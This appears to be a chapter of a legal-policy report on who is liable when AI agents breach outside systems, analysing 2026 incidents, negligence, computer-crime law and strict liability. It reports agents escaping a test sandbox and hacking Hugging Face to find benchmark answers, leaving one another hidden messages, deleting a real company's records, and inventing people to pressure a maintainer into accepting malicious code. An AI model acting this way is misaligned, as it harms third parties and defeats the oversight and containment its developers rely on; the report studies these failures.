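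Public nuisance law serves this aim because the state can act before anyone suffers a serious injury, and on behalf of people who have no connection with OpenAI. California courts have applied it broadly. In 2017 an appeal court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous, although nobody could show whose paint was in which house. Courts elsewhere have been more sceptical. Oklahoma's highest court, for instance, refused in 2021 to treat the marketing of opioids as a public nuisance.

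According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI company has found. It also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The first point is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but a poor defence, because Thompson's objection to "someone else would have done it" applies here too. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

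Other states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general each filed a case on 14 October. Florida had already filed a ten-count lawsuit, described in PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. These cases concern a product that OpenAI sells and controls, so they raise fewer questions about where its responsibility ends.

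### What no regime covers

Nobody has a clear legal claim against a developer for raising the price of electricity or memory chips. Product liability requires a defect and an injury, and American negligence law generally excludes purely financial losses. In 2019 California's highest court denied compensation to businesses that lost customers because of a huge gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage. The EU requires developers to document how much energy their models consume, but not to compensate people whose bills rise. Rules on electricity charges can recover the cost of new power lines, as Oregon's do, but covering any other costs depends on developers' promises.

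The law also does little for the people who label data. An EU directive will make part of the UN's due diligence scheme binding from July 2029. Amendments in 2026 narrowed it to European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and foreign companies with that much turnover in the EU. A smaller developer that buys from an abusive contractor would have no duty under the directive.

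The Act also leaves a gap when systems are combined. Schnurr imagines a hospital that connects four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a later one uses that score to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward. The first vendor then makes its system more accurate for elderly patients under a plan that its original assessment covered, so the change is probably not a substantial modification. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the ward system may miss patients it used to catch, even though nobody has changed it. Each vendor has complied with the Act's rules on modification, but those rules don't make clear who should reassess the combined system.

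Article 25 of the EU AI Act makes a company the provider when it changes a system's purpose, but a general-purpose agent may start doing high-risk work without anyone having decided that it should. For example, an employer's AI office assistant, asked to "deal with the applications", might start rejecting candidates on its own. Schnurr considers the rule poorly suited to this kind of case.

The assistant might also call outside services that nobody chose in advance. The requirement for a written agreement covers any service used in a high-risk system, but no one can sign an agreement with a website that an agent finds and uses once. The services may be agents too, and *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that the protocols agents use to communicate can confirm that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. A rejected candidate could still complain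 about the employer, but might never learn which other companies' agents had contributed to the decision.

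## Who answers when a developer's AI agent breaches someone else's systems?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other organisations' computers. These cases test how far a developer is responsible for damage to systems it doesn't own. The developer may never have dealt with the system's owner, but it trained the model that did the damage.

### The Hugging Face breach

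In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, could find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the test without the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct internet access.

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's trials. Some of those may be impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. They left one another messages on a shared service that supplied them with software, and used a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might store the answers, and broke in to look for them.

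| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | An agent leaves its first message, asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; around this time, an OpenAI team notices some forbidden access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the ExploitGym test, and they decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the shared service, and shut it down |
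| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 20 July | After a new alert the day before, OpenAI realises that its agents were probably responsible |
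| 21 July | OpenAI says so in public |

OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to recognise its role. Fortune (2026) reports that the company apparently didn't know its agents had hacked an outside firm until Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with help from AI monitoring. The agents had run commands on 41 of the worker programs that process its datasets, and had taken passwords and keys, some private data, and four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts.

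Hugging Face, the victim, did most of the cleanup: it closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. It tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. OpenAI (2026) offered help with the investigation and access to its models for defence, but its public statement mentions no payment.

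OpenAI had by far the most control over these events. By 5 July it also knew that agents in this test had taken over part of its own network, which made an attack on someone else's easier to foresee. It concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals, and says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Hugging Face also had flaws, and some of its users had left login details where anyone could find them. A court might reduce a careless victim's compensation, but even careful companies have undiscovered flaws, and Hugging Face could not prepare for a test it didn't know about.

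### The Medicare breach and the duty to tell

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* reports that OpenAI apologised in October and said it was working to do better.

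The delay in telling the victim is a separate failing from the breach. Hugging Face could contain its intruder because it noticed the intrusion. An organisation that hasn't noticed can't check its records, close the gap or warn the people affected until the developer tells it. Telling the victim takes little effort, and often only the developer can do it, so a developer should have a duty to do it even when it could not have foreseen the breach.

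*Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the White House ordered the leading developers to disclose known incidents immediately and help repair the damage. The order followed Anthropic's admission that an agent had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic told the authorities months late, apparently because it had only just found the incident in old logs. A duty to report known incidents gives little protection unless developers must also check their logs for incidents.

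### Irregular's open connection

Meta used an outside company, Irregular, to test its models' hacking skills. In early July, a Meta model that was supposed to stay inside a simulation exploited a flaw in a real online service. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, accessed information and changed a website's database.

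Irregular built the simulation. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said staff had not configured the isolation controls for the tests, and cited time pressure. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that in some of the tests, engineers had also unknowingly given the fictional target company a name that matched a little-known real domain. The models received the target's address inside the simulation, but in a handful of runs they targeted the real domain.

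Meta learned of the breach from Irregular. Meta's spokesperson attributed the internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and promised a full account once the company had the facts (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). Irregular stressed that no model had escaped from a sandbox, and argued that the various breaches were not materially separate incidents, because they came from one test scenario. A critic quoted by The Record replied that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The critic is right, because each organisation that an agent entered has its own losses.

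Meta's explanation is true but incomplete. The breach needed both an open connection and a model that would attack the systems it reached. Irregular controlled the connection. Meta had trained the model and chosen the tester, and it could have asked for proof that the test was offline.

Anthropic has accepted more responsibility. The same partner's misconfigured tests let four Claude models into real systems, once as early as January 2026, though Anthropic found that case only in August. Anthropic's first report, in July, described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic later withdrew that account after a closer study found that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had taken reckless actions to finish their tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its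 target was a real company, assumed the company was within the scope of the exercise, and deleted some of the company's records.

Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But it also says that Claude should behave well when other protections fail, so it treats the tester's mistake and the model's conduct as separate faults. Outside testers must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run unreleased models without safeguards.

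### The AI Security Institute's deliberate choice

In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, compared seven models on simulated company networks. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' hacking filters, which it was allowed to do as a trusted tester.

AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. It found no resulting damage, but says that in several cases only human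 vigilance prevented harm.

| Party | What it controlled | What it knew beforehand | What it later accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irregular | The test network and the fictional target | That internet access can let models leave a test | That it had set up the isolation wrongly |
| Meta | The model's training and the choice of tester | Nothing about the open connection, on its account | That its model exploited a real service |
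| AISI | Internet access, filters, instructions and monitoring | That access was on and the filters were off | That it was too slow to reconsider this, and had no live monitoring built for the test |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5's training | That earlier models had sometimes been reckless | That Mythos 5's conduct was seriously dishonest |

AISI also admits that it never told the agents not to deceive people, and that some runs wrongly led them to think the task had no permitted solution. Willison was most surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access at all. AISI says such settings were common in tests of advanced models, and that it failed to notice when better models had made them too dangerous.

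But the setting doesn't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. When AISI replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when it was told that its target was a real, unrelated person (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own review, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

A reasonable split makes the tester responsible for what an agent can reach and the developer responsible for what the agent does with that access. But a public tester makes no profit from this work, while the developer gains a safer product. If testers had to pay for everything a model did, they might stop testing the most dangerous models. The developer should therefore bear a good part of the cost unless the tester was careless.

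### Why negligence is hard to prove

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an exercise, OpenAI would have had to pay for the damage, however carefully it had trained that employee. The law professor Gabriel Weil makes this comparison in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, an essay published days after OpenAI admitted the breach. But the law doesn't treat an AI agent as an employee, or as a person who can commit a wrong, so Hugging Face would have to show that carelessness by OpenAI or its staff caused its losses.

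Weil thought this would be difficult. A court would first have to decide what reasonable care means in training, testing and containing an advanced model, when even developers can't verify that a model will behave as they intend. The developer also holds most of the evidence. OpenAI's precautions did not look obviously careless, because it had forbidden such conduct, trained the models to avoid it and isolated the test.

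OpenAI's later technical report contains more evidence that a claimant could use. OpenAI staff traced an alert to this test on 27 June and let the test continue, and they resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. Under Learned Hand's test, a court would weigh the burden of a longer pause against the risk of another escape. OpenAI would probably reply that the leaders responsible did not yet grasp the significance of the agents' messages, and the court would then ask whether they should have.

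When a model does something harmful for the first time, it is hard to show that its developer should have foreseen it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the New York Times, in the article that The Indian Express reprinted, that there could be "victims without perpetrators". The defence that the harm was unforeseeable weakens each time such an incident is disclosed, and a developer whose agents broke out of a test in 2027 could hardly say that nobody had expected it.

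Courts also treat a departure from an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, as Lawfare explains, so a defendant benefits if its rivals tested their models in the same way. But a defendant that followed common practice can still be negligent, because a whole industry can be careless. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, Judge Hand held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tug companies provided radios.

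A claimant may not need to explain exactly why a model misbehaved. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that when a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without studying the car's software. A court might do the same when an agent is found on someone else's server. Hugging Face would still have to overcome the usual bar on claims for purely financial losses.

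### Why computer-crime law looks for intent

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who "intentionally" access a computer without permission. An AI agent isn't a legal person, however persistently it tries to break in. OpenAI's employees are, but nothing suggests that they wanted their models to enter Hugging Face's systems. There is therefore no legal person who both carried out the break-in and intended it.

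Victims can also sue under the Act for certain losses, but they face the same difficulty. California's AB 316 bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system acted autonomously, according to Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*. The company can still dispute whether it caused the harm, whether it could have foreseen the harm and whether others were at fault.

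A prison sentence should require intent, because an engineer who misconfigures a test has not set out to break into anything. A manager who knew that agents were breaking into other companies and let them continue would be in a different position. But intent is a poor test for compensation. After the Medicare breach, an Australian official said that liability had to be "traced back to the intent of a person or a company", a standard under which probably nobody would be liable for the breach.

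The user's intent may not determine who is responsible either. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to book a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. If the user only wanted a place in the class, the other customer has no obvious wrongdoer to blame.

### The case for strict liability

Weil would make developers pay for the harm without proof that they were careless. The law already does this for activities that stay dangerous despite reasonable care, such as blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. He thinks the Hugging Face breach shows that developing the most advanced models is one of these activities, because OpenAI's precautions looked reasonable and still failed. A developer that expects to pay for every escape has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent one, without judges having to specify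 how its sandbox should work.

*Product liability*, an editorial in the newspaper DT Next, cites a precedent from the law professor Bryan Choi. Lawmakers imposed strict liability on aviation when flying was new and dangerous.

Weil sees that liability stops deterring a company once the damage exceeds what it can pay. He would therefore require developers to carry insurance, starting when they first use a model internally or even earlier. For risks too large to insure, he suggests punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, in proportion to the danger the company created. Suppose an escape costs its victim $1 million but also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of uninsurable damage:

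0.0001 × $1 trillion = $100 million

A court might add about $100 million to the compensation. But nobody knows how to estimate the 1 in 10,000 chance behind that figure, and a tenfold error in it would change the added amount tenfold.

Weil also supports the principle behind bills in Rhode Island and New York. Under it, a developer would be liable, however careful it was, when its system did something that would be a civil wrong if a person did it, unless a user or intermediary intended the conduct or was negligent. This covers the Hugging Face case well, but Meta might not be liable, because a court could find that Irregular was negligent in leaving the connection open. The owner of the damaged website would then depend on Irregular, a small testing firm, being able to pay.

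Keith Porcaro, a law professor at Duke University, avoids that problem in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026). He proposes treating advanced AI as an "ultrahazardous" activity, the legal name for Weil's category, and suggests that the company hosting a model and the model's user might be jointly and severally liable. OpenAI was both host and user in the Hugging Face case. When a developer hosts the model and an outside firm tests it, the victim could, under his proposal, claim the whole loss from the developer.

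It is less clear who counts as the host. It makes sense to include a company that runs a model for customers, but not a cloud company that only rents out the machines and can't see what an agent is doing. Porcaro acknowledges a more basic obstacle. Courts have usually reserved this category for physical harm, and most AI breaches so far have involved data. He thinks courts might extend it, particularly where a cyberattack causes physical damage, or that state legislatures could.

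### Objections

Kahn identifies three possible drawbacks of strict liability: it might not work, it could hold back open-source AI, and it could push developers into their customers' businesses.

Calo told Axios that American courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Legislatures would probably have to make the change that Weil and Porcaro want. Calo thinks negligence liability can still improve testing, as it has in computer security.

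Strict liability could also make developers less honest about breaches. Anthropic found its fourth incident while gathering records for outside investigators, and then scanned about 481 million transcripts for more. A company that had to pay for every breach it discovered would have a reason to search less thoroughly. Legislators could counter this by requiring developers to keep logs and let outsiders inspect them, and by setting heavier penalties for concealment.

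Open-weight models are a harder problem because strict liability could make their developers pay for agents that strangers have built and altered, and many would stop publishing weights. Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model to investigate the attack and would have been worse off without it. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) argues that open systems should nonetheless meet the same standards as closed ones, with a narrow exemption for genuine non-commercial research. The exemption would cover a university laboratory but not a company such as Moonshot.

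Liability seems fairer when it depends on who controls the agent. A developer that runs an agent itself can watch it and stop it, so strict liability suits that case. When someone else runs a downloaded copy, the developer should be liable only for negligence, and the operator should answer for the agent's access.

Kahn's third drawback, which follows from the same incentive, is that a developer who had to pay whenever a software firm's product did damage might prefer to sell that product itself and control how it works. The developer could instead require the software firm by contract to cover part of the loss, but small firms may be unable to afford that. The bills that Weil supports would reduce the problem, because a software firm's negligence would relieve the developer of liability.

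### What the developers changed

OpenAI paused some of its work immediately after the Hugging Face breach, and in August it stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring increases the computing needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%.

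OpenAI also changed what happens after an alert. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting worrying behaviour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, it expects them to pause the work, whereas in June they let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. By November, a central system could cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Someone still has to give that order, and OpenAI has said it is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

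These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a model in training used a faulty setting to reach the internet and contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused its most advanced training until 1 October. OpenAI had its own agents attack the connections it had kept open for purposes such as logging, and they found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

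OpenAI then decided to train its most advanced models with stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the restriction will last until better safeguards justify wider access, but that OpenAI hasn't said what those safeguards would be.

Two weeks earlier, on 9 October, Anthropic had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Irregular has cut off access entirely for the models it tests, according to Semafor. AISI still allows access, but its staff now have to justify each decision to grant it.

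Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that disconnecting data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in places such as Iowa. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that he doubted whether the safety benefit would justify this burden for a company acting alone. But several organisations have now adopted some form of isolation, which will make it harder for a rival to argue in court that leaving a test online was reasonable.

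The new limits apply to training and testing. Customers buy agents to book classes, send emails and use other live services, so a developer can't keep those agents offline. It has to rely on monitoring, restrictions on what each agent may do, and how the model behaves.
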